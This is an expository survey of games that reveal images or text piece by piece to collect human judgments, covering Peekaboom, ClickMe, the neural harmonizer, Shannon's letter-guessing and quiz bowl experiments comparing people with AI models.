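Peek can type only letters. The guess box is the only channel from Peek to Boom, and players used it to chat. They often began with "hi", apologised with "sorry" when they had been slow, and typed the missed word after passing on a picture. Two strangers could also use it to swap usernames for a messaging service and then pass each other the answers. Banning digits and symbols makes this harder but not impossible, since some usernames contain only letters. Von Ahn and colleagues could have hidden every guess that wasn't in the dictionary, but they left those guesses visible because they had never seen anyone try to cheat this way.

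Pooling handles errors that the other four rules miss. Suppose each pair has a one in ten chance of opening a particular irrelevant patch, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of three pairs open it is then under 3%, so a rule that keeps only patches opened by at least two pairs will usually drop it. But pooling only removes errors that players don't share. If many players share a bad habit, adding more rounds makes the habit look like solid evidence.

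For the same reason, von Ahn and Dabbish worried about someone posting "let's all type 'a'" on a popular website. Random pairing doesn't prevent cheating if everyone follows the same plan. They intended to watch for a sudden drop in the time pairs took to agree, and then to add many programs that replayed honest past games, so that typing "a" would no longer produce matches. Another option was to make each matched word taboo for the rest of the session, so that "a" could match only once.

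Games may not always need to keep players from talking. Siu helped build Gwario, a version of *Super Mario Bros.* in which players classify everyday items by collecting them in place of coins. Two people played in the same room, and their answers tended to be more accurate when they were allowed to talk. Players who discuss an item can correct each other's mistakes. In Peekaboom, talking would do more harm than good, because a correct guess is informative only if Peek hasn't been told the answer.

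### Competition and rewards

Designers often add competition or prizes to keep people playing, and a few experiments have measured how this affects the data. In *Fight or Unite*, Goh, Ang and colleagues randomly assigned 103 students to label pictures for five minutes in one of three ways. Some used a plain form, some played a cooperative game like the ESP Game, and some played a competitive game. In the competitive game, two players raced to be first to type a label from a list that three researchers had prepared, and they lost points for typing taboo words, which they couldn't see. Goh and colleagues counted how many of each person's labels were on the researchers' list.

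| | Plain form | Cooperative game | Competitive game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 34 | 36 |
| Labels on the researchers' list | 19.24 | 12.29 | 13.67 |
| Of these, generic words, colours and minor details | 8.65 | 3.35 | 6.78 |
| Of these, main parts of the picture | 8.67 | 6.59 | 5.06 |
| How much people liked it (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 3.94 | 4.31 |

People who used the plain form produced the most good labels, yet they liked it least and rated it the least useful for labelling pictures. Several players said the games rushed them. All three versions produced very few of the most specific labels, about two per person. The two games showed no statistically reliable difference in how much players liked them or in their total number of labels.

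A game may still be worth building. The plain form yielded 57% more good labels than the cooperative game in the same five minutes, so people would have to play the game for about 1.6 times as long to produce as many. Volunteers might easily do that for a game they enjoy, but a five-minute laboratory session can't show whether they would. Comparing the two games also doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because only one of them hid the taboo words. Pe-Than, Goh and Lee point out in *Does it matter how you play?* that few studies compare such games with a non-game version, without which Goh and colleagues would have missed their main result.

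In *Collaboration versus competition* (Siu, Zook and Riedl, 2014), players of Cabbage Quest sorted everyday objects by where one could buy them, under either cooperative or competitive scoring. In *Reward Systems in Human Computation Games*, Siu and Riedl (2016) describe the outcome as a possible trade-off between better answers under cooperation and more engaged players under competition. Goh and colleagues' figures fit this only loosely. Their competitive players named fewer of the main parts of each picture and more of the generic details, but the difference in main parts was not statistically reliable.

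Siu and Riedl kept the task the same and varied whether players could choose their reward. In their cooking game, 78 people matched ingredients to recipes, and each correct answer earned currency that went toward a leaderboard, clothes for a cartoon chef or instalments of a story. The game let 38 players choose their reward before each round and assigned one at random to the other 40. Players who could choose scored an average of 0.724 out of 1 and took 10.5 seconds per task, compared with 0.696 and 11.5 seconds for the others.

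The whole improvement came from the students, who made up half the players. Students who could choose scored 0.725, compared with 0.670 for those who couldn't. The other half were paid workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, who scored about 0.72 either way and were slightly slower when they had a choice. The evidence for a benefit is therefore a comparison of 16 students with 23. The change is still easy to try, since the two versions differed by a single screen.

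Rewards may do less to keep people playing. Siu and Riedl included a button for players to press when they would normally have quit, and 62 of the 78 players pressed it within the twenty-minute session. The most common reason was that the tasks were repetitive. Reveal games need many rounds on the same kind of material, so their players are likely to want to quit for the same reason.

### When honesty is the best move

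Prizes make people want to win, so they will give false data if it helps them. Gundry and Deterding (2018) address this problem in *Intrinsic Elicitation* by proposing games in which an honest answer is necessary for pursuing the game's goal, is the best strategy and takes the least effort.

Peekaboom's hint buttons nearly make careful play the winning strategy. A hint earns extra points only if Peek then guesses the word, and a false hint would mislead Peek, so Boom has good reason to press the correct button. But the extra points also give Boom a reason to press it when Peek needs no help, so the use of a hint is weak evidence of how hard the picture was. Revealing the picture rewards careful play more clearly, because showing the dog is the surest way to get the word "dog" from a stranger who can see nothing else.

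Agreement scoring doesn't reward careful play when players have to explain a model's output. The classifier described earlier recognised horse pictures by a tag naming the photograph's source. In a game, two players might see such a picture with the classifier's answer, "horse", and score if they type the same reason. If nine players in ten would type "the horse's shape" and one in ten has noticed the tag and suspects it is the real reason, that player has a 90% chance of a match by typing "shape" and a 10% chance by typing "tag", so the winning move is to type "shape".

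Pooling more rounds would only make "shape" look better supported. Taboo words would eventually rule out "shape", "legs" and "rider". Players might then suggest "tag", but they might also suggest any other reason that two strangers can agree on, and the game wouldn't show which one was true. A bonus for rare answers would reward unusual reasons whether or not they were right. Agreement scoring works in the ESP Game because strangers usually expect each other to type something that is really in the picture, but the same isn't true of a model's reasons. If players scored points for predicting the classifier's answers instead, noticing the tag would raise their scores.

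## Can a program replace one of the players?

A two-player reveal game needs two strangers online at the same moment. Clicktionary put arriving players in a virtual waiting room, and anyone who still had no partner after two minutes played with an image-recognition network instead. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* leaves the games played with the network out of its results. Linsley and colleagues made maps for a few hundred pictures using only human pairs, and found it impossible to go much further because matching players was too hard. Most of the pictures came from ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs.

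If a program takes over one of the roles, people can play alone at any hour. However, a correct guess by a program may not mean the same thing as a correct guess by a person.

### Replaying recorded games

Peekaboom's program for a player left without a partner could play Boom by repeating an earlier player's clicks. A human Peek who guesses the word from those clicks still provides evidence, because a second person has recognised the object from the same circles. But the program can't react to Peek's guesses. If Peek types "elephant" when the word is "trunk", it won't ping the trunk.

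Playing Peek is harder, since the program can't recognise anything. Von Ahn and colleagues gave it the list of circles from a recorded game. The program crosses off each circle as the human Boom clicks there, makes a few wrong guesses as the list gets shorter, and types the right word when the list is empty. It doesn't guess "dog" unless Boom uncovers the dog, so the round feels real.

Such a round is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose the earlier Boom revealed the dog's face and the new one reveals its body, which most people would also recognise as a dog's. The program won't give the answer until the new player reveals the face. If the researchers counted these rounds, the face would look more important with each one, only because the program had made each new player agree with an earlier one. The program also can't play a picture until two people have played it, so it can't be used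 for new pictures.

### One person in both roles

*Fine-Grained Crowdsourcing for Fine-Grained Recognition* (Deng, Krause and Li, 2013) describes Bubbles, a game that needs no partner. The player sees example photographs of two bird species and then a new photograph, blurred and without colour so that only a rough outline is visible. The player has to decide which of the two species it shows, and can click to reveal circles in full detail. The photographs already have labels, so the program only has to keep score. Peekaboom would not have worked here, because a player would have had to type the species' name, and few players would know a name like "Northern Flicker".

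A game with two possible answers invites guessing, and the scoring is meant to prevent it. Deng and colleagues suggest 100 points for a correct answer and a loss of 300 for a wrong one. The reward shrinks as the player reveals more, typically reaching zero at about 30% of the box around the bird. Passing is free. If $s$ is the reward still on offer and $p$ the player's chance of being right, answering beats passing only when

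$$p\,s - 300(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{300}{300+s}.$$

The player should be at least 75% sure before guessing when the full 100 points are available, and at least 86% sure when 50 points are left. A blind guess loses 100 points on average.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 275 workers played 90,659 rounds. They answered 71% correctly and 14% wrongly, and skipped the rest. In more than 90% of the successful rounds, they had revealed less than a tenth of the box. What they revealed depended on which two species they had to tell apart. Players often revealed the black patch on the head to tell a Common Tern from a Herring Gull, but looked at the tip of the beak and the length of the tail to tell a Common Tern from an Arctic Tern. The same photograph would therefore get a different importance map for a different pair of species.

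Deng and colleagues say that the areas a high scorer chose must be important. That is too strong. Players don't know the answer when they start, so they will open some circles only to find nothing useful there. The blurred outline also helps, and the map gives it no credit, which is why Clicktionary starts from a blank picture. (Deng and colleagues reduced this problem by increasing the blur in new games until players needed the circles.)

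The circles were still useful overall. Deng and colleagues turned each one into a small detector that searched the same part of other photographs for similar textures and colours, then trained a classifier on the detectors' scores. The classifier correctly identified 32.8% of test photographs among 200 species. With randomly placed circles, its accuracy was 26.5%, about the same as the best earlier method, so the improvement came from where people had clicked.

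The data were also very cheap. Workers received an average of seven cents for a task of about 27 rounds at 25 seconds a round, or roughly 37 cents an hour. The low cost may not mean that they enjoyed the game, because they could not submit the task until they had scored enough points. Deng and colleagues expected people to volunteer to play, but this experiment didn't test that.

### A guesser who comes later

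A human guesser doesn't have to be online at the same time as the revealer. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, gave workers a blurred picture and a question such as "How many players are visible in the image?" The workers dragged the mouse over the parts that would help answer the question to sharpen them. Later, other people tried to answer it from the partly sharpened picture.

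Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task:

| What the revealer saw, besides the question | Correct answers from the second group |
|---|---|
| Blurred picture | 75.2% |
| Blurred picture and the answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred picture, the answer and the sharp original | 71.2% |
| (No revealer: the second group saw the original) | 80.0% |

Revealers who didn't know the answer sometimes stopped too soon. They might find two players, answer "2", and never sharpen the third. Revealers who could see the original had the most information but did worst. Das and colleagues attributed this to the task being unnatural, since it asks people to imagine not seeing what is in front of them. Peekaboom's Boom also sees the original, but can adjust in response to Peek's wrong guesses, which a guesser who comes later can't provide.

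The 78.7% is close to the 80% that people scored with the whole picture. It is unclear how much the sharpened parts contributed, because Das and colleagues give no score for the blurred picture with nothing sharpened, and people can answer some questions from a blur or from the question alone.

About 800 workers produced maps for nearly 60,000 pairs of questions and pictures. Das and colleagues compared maps using rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the parts of a picture in the same order of importance and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Different people's maps for the same question had an average correlation of 0.623, but even a fixed map that favours the middle of the picture had a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps. Photographers put things in the middle and people ask about those things, so two maps can be similar without either revealing much about the question.

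The maps from two question-answering networks correlated with the human maps at only about 0.25. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that didn't favour the middle of the image, the better network's correlation fell to 0.114.

### From Clicktionary to ClickMe

Clicktionary's rules are stricter than Peekaboom's. Once the revealer clicks, small patches keep appearing under the mouse until the guesser gets the answer, each one touching or overlapping the last. The revealer can't pause, speed up or scatter patches around the picture. The score counts patches, so unnecessary ones worsen it, unlike in Peekaboom. The resulting maps of revealed areas are very consistent. When the researchers randomly split the 46 players in their first experiment into two groups, the groups' average maps had a rank correlation of 0.88.

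ClickMe keeps the human revealer and replaces the guesser with a network. The player sees a picture and its category, clicks once, and then paints over the most informative parts. The network receives only those parts, enlarged slightly to give it a chance of recognising the object in time. The player wins if the right category is among the network's top five guesses, out of 1,000 categories, within seven seconds. Faster wins earn more points.

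Between February and September 2017, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 pictures. Twenty-five contests with gift card prizes drew people to the site. At seven seconds a round, the average player spent at most about 45 minutes painting.

At this scale, ClickMe collected less data on each picture, with an average of 2.4 maps, while 23 pairs played Clicktionary's first experiment. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* describes Clicktionary's data as more reliable and ClickMe's as far more plentiful. The Brown University laboratory that runs ClickMe has since relaunched it. Its project lead, Jay Gopal, told The American Bazaar (2025) that the aim was to collect many maps of every ImageNet picture, so that the researchers could check agreement and average out individual differences. The new version pays weekly cash prizes, with $50 for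 first place according to Brown University's *What is ClickMe?*. Gopal said the team kept looking for new ways to make sure winners played fairly.

ClickMe also weakened the link between winning and the data, because a win shows only that the revealed parts were enough for a network, not for a person. The network succeeded in about half the rounds, and Linsley and colleagues kept the maps from the other half too. They used a network instead of a plain timer because it made the game more entertaining and discouraged people from painting at random.

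Evidence that the maps are good therefore has to come from outside the game. Linsley and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.58 between the maps of two randomly chosen players who painted the same picture, and 0.18 when the players painted unrelated pictures. The agreement on unrelated pictures comes from general habits, such as painting near the middle, and the additional agreement on the same picture comes from the picture itself.

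They also put ten pictures from Clicktionary into ClickMe. The two games' maps had a correlation of 0.59, about the same as the 0.55 between two separate runs of Clicktionary. Replacing the human guesser with a network thus changed the maps no more than recruiting new people did, although ten pictures is a small sample.

The best evidence that a program can replace one of the players is the timed test with 120 people described earlier, in which accuracy at spotting animals reached its maximum with 6% of the pixels visible. The game itself had no human guessers, but people who guessed afterwards confirmed that the painted parts were enough to spot the animals.

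### Did players adapt to the network?

ClickMe's scoring rewards players for finding whatever makes the network answer correctly. If players had learned to do that, the maps would mix what people need with what this network responds to. Linsley and colleagues argue that players did not learn this and had little chance to. The average player saw 380 pictures from a pool of 1,000 categories, so most categories came up once or not at all. Players also didn't know how the network processed the parts they had painted.

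The main test covered the 200 people who played most. Their network partner succeeded in 53.64% of rounds in the first half of their play and 53.61% in the second. The reported statistics imply a standard error of very roughly three-quarters of a percentage point, so the test would probably have detected an improvement of more than about two points.

This is stronger evidence against slow learning than against fast learning. The same 200 people had a success rate of 49.30% in their first ten rounds and 52.20% in the next ten. Linsley and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference, but each figure rests on only 2,000 rounds, and the success rate did rise towards the later average. Players may have learned something about the network at the start, or may just have got used to the mouse. The test also compared only success rates, although players earned points for speed.

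Even so, the maps' agreement with Clicktionary makes it unlikely that players had adapted much. The maps are therefore probably useful for studying how people recognise things, but not for finding the network's reasons. If the guesser had been the horse classifier, painting the source tag would probably have won the round at once. Players would have painted the horse instead, and neither a slow win nor running out of time would have led them to suspect the tag.

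To find a model's reasons this way, a designer would have to make learning possible. Players would need to see the same category many times, with time to experiment and a display of how each patch changed the model's confidence. Some of them might then discover the tag. Their maps would still show only what is sufficient for the model when the rest of the picture is blank, and the researchers would have to remove the tag from whole pictures to confirm that the model relies on it there. (In the opposite arrangement, where a program reveals and a person guesses, the round tests whether people understand the program's explanation.)

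### Training a network on the maps

Linsley and colleagues built ClickMe to improve networks, on the theory that a network might learn better if it knew which parts of a picture people consider important. They started from ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, and added an attention module at six of its layers. An attention module assigns a weight to each location in the picture and multiplies the network's internal activity there by that weight. Normally a network learns these weights only from being told whether it named the picture correctly. Linsley and colleagues added a penalty for weights that differ from the human map:

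$$L = L_C + \lambda \sum_{l} \left\lVert \frac{H_l}{\lVert H_l \rVert_2} - \frac{A_l}{\lVert A_l \rVert_2} \right\rVert_2.$$

$L_C$ is the usual penalty for naming the picture wrongly, $A_l$ is the attention map at layer $l$, and $H_l$ is the human map resized to match. Dividing each map by its length removes differences in overall strength, so the comparison depends only on the pattern. For example, if the human map of a four-cell picture is $(3,4,0,0)$, an attention map of $(6,8,0,0)$ has the same pattern and a penalty of zero. An attention map of $(0,4,3,0)$ becomes $(0,\,0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$ after the division and the human map becomes $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0,\,0)$, so the distance between them is about 0.85.

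The number $\lambda$ sets how much the human map matters compared with the right answer. Linsley and colleagues tried a range of values and chose 6, which improved both accuracy and the match with people.

They trained networks on the pictures that had ClickMe maps, and on the full ImageNet collection, where about 15% of the pictures had maps. Top-1 error is the share of test pictures for which the network's first choice is wrong. The last column shows how closely the networks match human maps on the smaller set, on a scale where 100 is the match between two people.

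| Network | Top-1 error, ClickMe pictures | Top-1 error, full collection | Match with human maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.68% | 28.60% | 43.61 |
| ResNet-50 trained on the maps, no attention module | 61.32% | not reported | 31.18 |
| With attention module, no maps | 53.90% | 27.28% | 64.21 |
| With attention module, trained on boxes | 58.14% | 27.24% | 76.42 |
| With attention module, trained on the maps | 49.29% | 26.17% | 88.56 |

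The maps reduced the error by 4.6 percentage points on the smaller set and by 1.1 on the larger one. The benefit probably shrank because the larger set had far more pictures for the network to learn from, and most of them had no map.

The boxes in the fourth row are rectangles that Linsley and colleagues drew around each ClickMe map. They increased the error on the smaller set and made almost no difference on the larger one. The useful information was evidently in details that a box does not record, such as the emphasis on a face over a flank. Peekaboom's demonstration also turned its counts into boxes, so it may have discarded the more valuable part of its data.

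For the second row, Linsley and colleagues pushed the network's ordinary internal activity towards the maps without an attention module. The error fell slightly, but the right category was missing from the network's top five guesses a little more often, and the network matched people less closely. The maps seem to help only when the network has a suitable place to use them.

The network was trained to match the maps, so a match of 88.56 is less impressive than it looks. It also doesn't prove that the network relies on the parts its attention map highlights, because a shortcut carries the unweighted activity around each attention module and adds it back in afterwards. The network could in principle put its attention on the dog's face, which reduces the penalty, while information about the background still got through by the shortcut.

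### Changing what the network relies on

The method in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, called the neural harmonizer, applies the penalty to a saliency map instead of an attention map. For each pixel, this map gives the gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Any standard network has such a map, so the method needs no special module. With $G$ for the network's map and $H$ for the human one, the penalty is

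$$\lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert z\big(B_i(G)\big)^{+} - z\big(B_i(H)\big)^{+} \right\rVert_2,$$

where $B_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to the $i$-th of $N$ sizes, $z$ rescales it to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the plus sign sets everything below average to zero. The network therefore has to match people on which parts matter most, at coarse and fine scales, and is free to differ on the rest.

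The researchers first measured how well 84 existing networks matched people, on a scale where 100% is the agreement between two groups of people. The best match was 38%, and the most accurate network scored 22%. A single average of all the ClickMe maps, which isn't specific to any picture, matched people better than about half of the networks did.

They then trained four networks with the harmonizer. For one of them, a vision transformer (a newer type of network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to each other), the match rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy improved by 4%. The maps made this network both more human-like and more accurate, although among existing networks the more accurate ones tended to be less human-like.

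A separate test suggests that the training changed more than the saliency map. The researchers ran a timed animal test like ClickMe's on 199 people, using Clicktionary's maps to choose the visible pixels, and gave the networks the same pictures. As more pixels became visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose in much the same way as people's, although it had not been trained to do this. The ordinary transformer needed more visible pixels. This result is better evidence than a matching map because it concerns what the network does when parts of the picture are missing.

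Harmonizing a network narrows the gap between plausible and faithful explanations by changing the network itself. People tend to assume that a classifier recognised the horse by its head, and the training makes that assumption more accurate. It doesn't reveal how the original classifier worked, and it could do harm where the network has found a real clue that people miss. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) acknowledge in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that strategies unlike those people use may be highly valuable in analysing biomedical images.

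### Newer vision models

Linsley, Feng and Serre repeated the comparison with a large collection of networks from the previous decade. The network that best matched the ClickMe maps had been trained on pictures altered to mislead it, and it accounted for about half of the variation in the maps. More accurate networks matched them much less closely. Some relied on backgrounds or even on labels within the picture. For example, some vision transformers used watermarks, much as the horse classifier used its tag.

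The same paper reports that harmonized networks were better at predicting the activity of neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that responds to objects. Since the ClickMe choices came from human players, this is fairly independent evidence that the maps capture something about how primates see. It is still unclear why more accurate networks become less like people. The harmonizer's inventors considered it equally likely that these networks had surpassed people or were exploiting quirks of ImageNet.

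Researchers still use the 2017 maps as a benchmark. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), for example, uses them to compare models that learn both to classify and to generate pictures, with different emphasis on each task.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reversed the comparison and asked whether people can predict what a model responds to. They tested six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled categories, and four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of pictures for general use. The researchers split each model's internal activity into recurring patterns, called features. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, with the active areas marked, and then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new picture. A score of 50 is chance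 and 100 is perfect.

People scored 86 on the larger of the two models trained on labels and between 71 and 80 on the four foundation models, which were about the same size. People could therefore predict all of these models to some extent, but the newer foundation models were harder to predict. Features that were active in a small, compact area were easier to locate.

Colin and colleagues found no link between these scores and how well a model performs other tasks, and concluded that greater capability doesn't explain the gap. But with only six models, a correlation has to be above about 0.8 to be statistically reliable, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

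In a second task, participants described features in words and rated their own confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, at 3.68 out of 5, but their descriptions of its features agreed with each other less than for any other model. People also clicked least accurately on DINOv2. A game that rated models by players' confidence, instead of checking their clicks against the model, would have ranked DINOv2 as the easiest of the six to understand.

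## How does the method work for text revealed word by word?

In Peekaboom, the revealer can open any patch of the picture next, but a text is normally revealed from the first word to the last, and the guesser decides only when to answer. Researchers used guessing to study text long before online games existed.

### Shannon's letter game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon measured how predictable English is by having a person guess a text letter by letter. The guesser saw the text so far and kept trying until they found the next letter, while Shannon recorded the number of tries. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, the guesser found 79 on the first try and 8 on the second, and only 8 took more than five tries. In a simpler version with one try per letter, most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text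 could still go several ways.

The list of tries contains the same information as the passage. A perfect twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could use the list to reconstruct every letter. Shannon could therefore use the numbers to put limits on the entropy of English, which is the average number of bits per letter in the most efficient code. If $q_i$ is the share of letters that an ideal guesser finds on try $i$, with $q_{28} = 0$, the entropy $F$ lies between two bounds:

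$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i \log_2 q_i.$$

Suppose the guesser finds 70% of the letters on the first try and 10% on each of the next three. The upper bound is 1.36 bits, and the lower bound is $4 \times 0.1 \times \log_2 4 = 0.80$ bits. The bounds differ because the totals don't show whether the guesser was slightly unsure about every letter or completely unsure about only some of them. In the first case, the four possible letters at each position have probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, which gives 1.36 bits. In the second, 60% of the letters are certain and each of the other 40% could equally be any of four letters, which gives $0.4 \times 2 = 0.80$ bits.

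A guesser who can't see any of the text should start with a space, which is right 18% of the time. When the guesser could see the previous 100 letters, the first guess was right 80% of the time, and Shannon put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. If all 27 symbols were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.76 bits. These figures are rough, as shown by the upper bound, which rises from 2.2 bits with five visible letters to 2.8 with six even though more context can't make a text less predictable.

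The number of tries also doesn't show how sure the guesser was, since someone who is 51% sure of an E and someone who is 99% sure will both try E first. In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, Cover and King (1978) had people bet on the next letter at odds of 27 for 1. A player who stakes a fraction $b$ of their money on the right letter ends up with $27b$ times as much, so their winnings reflect their confidence. But setting a percentage for every letter is a severe strain on people, according to *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026), which went back to counting tries. A reveal game where players had to state their confidence after every patch would have the same problem.

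### Quiz bowl

Quiz bowl is a trivia contest for teams of students. A moderator reads a question aloud, and any player may press a buzzer to interrupt and answer. Each team gets one attempt. As in a reveal game, a single answer stays hidden while the clues accumulate, whereas in Shannon's game the answer changes with every letter.

In *Quizbowl*, Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019) use a question about Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* as an example. It begins with an obscure fact about the librettist, who played a character in the first performance, and ends by asking for the Mozart opera "titled for an enchanted woodwind instrument". The clues have to get easier, because if an easy one came first, whoever pressed the buzzer fastest would win. Writers also try to make every clue, even the first, fit only one answer. Players complain about "neg bait", their term for openings that invite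 a reasonable wrong answer.

Researchers have used these questions since *Besting the Quiz Master* (2012), by Jordan Boyd-Graber and colleagues. Their website, the first for playing quiz bowl online, showed a question word by word until the player interrupted and typed a guess. They later shut it down, and quiz bowl players built an improved version. On the new site, 89,477 people practised 5.1 million times on 131,075 questions. After removing repeat plays and people who had played fewer than twenty questions, Rodriguez and colleagues had 3.9 million records. Each gives the question, the word at which the player interrupted, the guess and whether it was right. On average, players interrupted after 65% of the question and guessed correctly about 60% of the time.

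If a player correctly interrupts at word 47, the first 47 words were enough for that player, but as with pictures, the last part revealed may not have been the decisive one. With many players, a researcher can estimate the effect of clue $k$ as

$$d_k = \frac{c_k}{n_k},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of players who have not yet answered when the clue begins and $c_k$ is the number who answer correctly during it. If 5 of 100 players answer during the first sentence and 19 during the second, the second sentence scores $19/95$, or 20%. But this is its effect on people who have already heard the first sentence and not recognised the answer. They probably know less about opera than the full hundred. In a live match there is a further gap in the data, because a correct answer ends the question and nobody learns when the other players would have answered.

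### When to interrupt

Under the *Gameplay Rules* (2025) of National Academic Quiz Tournaments (NAQT), an American quiz organisation, a correct answer is worth 15 points before a marked point in the question and 10 points after it. The first team to interrupt with a wrong answer loses 5 points. A team that waits until the end of the question risks no penalty.

A player who interrupts with a chance $p$ of being right earns an average of $15p - 5(1-p) = 20p - 5$ points before the mark and $15p - 5$ after it. Interrupting is better than never answering if $p$ is above 1/4 before the mark or above 1/3 after it. But the player could also wait for another clue, and whether that is better than interrupting now depends on the opponent.

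Suppose the mark in the *Magic Flute* question comes after the third sentence, and take some invented but plausible chances:

| Latest clue | Player's chance of being right | Average points if the question is still open | Chance that it is still open | Average points overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The librettist's character asks for wine | 10% | −3.0 | 100% | −3.0 |
| He rings bells to summon his love | 35% | 2.0 | 95% | 1.9 |
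| A liar has a padlock put on his mouth | 60% | 7.0 | 80% | 5.6 |
| Tamino undergoes a series of tests | 85% | 7.8 | 55% | 4.3 |
| Mozart's opera about a woodwind instrument | 98% | 9.8 | 25% | 2.5 |

A player with no opponent should wait until the end, which earns 9.8 points on average. Against this opponent, the same player should interrupt after the third sentence, while only 60% sure. The table leaves out the points the opponent might score and the bonus question that a correct answer earns. When a player answers therefore depends on the opponent as well as the clues, so researchers can't directly compare records from solo practice with records from matches.

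### Playing with a program's help

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, used quiz bowl to test explanations. Each player had a program as a teammate. The program was a search engine that found the Wikipedia page or old quiz question most similar to the text so far and guessed that document's subject. It updated its guesses every four words, but only the human could interrupt. Feng and Boyd-Graber chose such a simple program because the matching text it showed on the screen was the actual reason for its guess, not an approximation.

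The screen could show three aids: the program's top ten guesses with their scores, highlighting of the important words in the question, and "evidence", meaning extracts from the best-matching documents. Each aid could be on or off, and the eight possible combinations varied at random from question to question. Feng and Boyd-Graber used 160 new questions and recruited 40 experts from a quiz bowl forum and 40 novices from Amazon Mechanical Turk. After dropping people who had answered very few questions, they analysed 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices.

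They then estimated how much each aid improved accuracy, controlling for the player, the question and when the player answered. Experts gained most from highlighting and novices from evidence. Having both gave experts an extra benefit but not novices, perhaps because novices had too much to read. For novices, seeing guesses and evidence together helped less than the sum of their separate effects. The 600 novice answers were spread over eight combinations of aids, or about 75 each, so the finer differences between aids are uncertain.

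Without aids, novices interrupted much later than experts. With aids, they interrupted at about the same point but were still less accurate. They got more answers right early on, but they also accepted bad suggestions that experts ignored. Feng and Boyd-Graber concluded that novices trusted the program too much. The experts competed against each other while the novices played alone, but that can't explain why novices interrupted earlier with the aids, because they played alone both with and without them.

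The evidence could help experts answer much earlier. On a question about Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, three experts who saw the evidence answered correctly before the halfway point, while the earliest correct answer without it came 72% of the way through. But true evidence did not always convince experts. For a question that mentioned a book with a preface titled "Ad Lectorem", the program correctly guessed Copernicus. Its evidence was a sentence stating that the preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him". Three experts rejected the guess, possibly because of the word "not", although the sentence supported it.

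The experiment measured whether explanations helped people win, a stricter test than asking whether people liked them. It can't show how players used the explanations, because Feng and Boyd-Graber did not track where players were looking. Players also didn't have to understand the program, since someone who recognised Thoreau from the extract could have answered without knowing how the program had found that extract.

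### Comparing people's confidence with a model's

The best players can tell when they know the answer, and *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) compared this ability in people and language models. Seventeen human teams and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral-7b-Instruct) played 93 matches on 243 questions, producing 1,749 records. A model interrupted a question when its confidence passed a preset threshold.

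Sung and colleagues also asked fifteen players to give a guess after every clue and say whether they would interrupt. This separates what people know from how sure they are, but one player called the task "remarkably hard". On most questions, players who had the right answer were more than 50% likely to interrupt, while the models were less than 45% likely. The models were usually more likely than people to interrupt with a wrong answer. As more clues appeared, people with the right answer became more likely to interrupt, while the models became less likely to.

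For each question, Sung and colleagues calculated an error score called CalScore:

$$\text{CalScore} = 1 - r\big(\mathbb{E}_t[(1-h_t)\,g_t\,c_t]\big).$$

Here $g_t$ is 1 if the model's guess at clue $t$ is right and −1 if it is wrong, $c_t$ is its confidence, and $h_t$ is meant to be the share of human teams that have already answered correctly. $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over the clues, and $r$ rescales the result to between 0 and 1. A wrong guess with 90% confidence contributes −0.9 if no team has answered correctly yet, but only −0.18 if 80% of them have. The idea is that a confident error does more harm when people don't yet know enough to spot it.

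Despite its name, CalScore partly measures knowledge. A model that is always 50% confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, but its right and wrong guesses would roughly cancel out, leaving its score near the middle of the scale. Another problem is that Sung and colleagues calculate $h_t$ by dividing the correct interruptions so far by all interruptions so far. If the first team to interrupt is right, $h_t$ is 1, even if the other sixteen teams don't know the answer.

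The contest was also harder for the models than for the people. While drafting a question, writers could see the guesses of an older model, GPT-3.5, and they revised their clues to fool it until at least the second-to-last sentence. Their instructions encouraged clues that made it confidently wrong. Sung and colleagues then set the models' thresholds using ordinary quiz questions, which weren't written to fool a model. The results show that these models' confidence didn't adjust to the harder questions, but not that the models would be as overconfident on ordinary ones.

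### Mixed teams in 2026

Boyd-Graber says in Terp's *Can AI and People Play Nice?* that computers now answer quiz bowl questions more accurately than skilled people. Recent contests therefore put people and programs on the same team. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 24 matches in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. The agents could interrupt on their own, and their teammates could mute them. The agents were wrong on 29.4% of their interruptions, compared with 20.0% for the humans. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind today's best.

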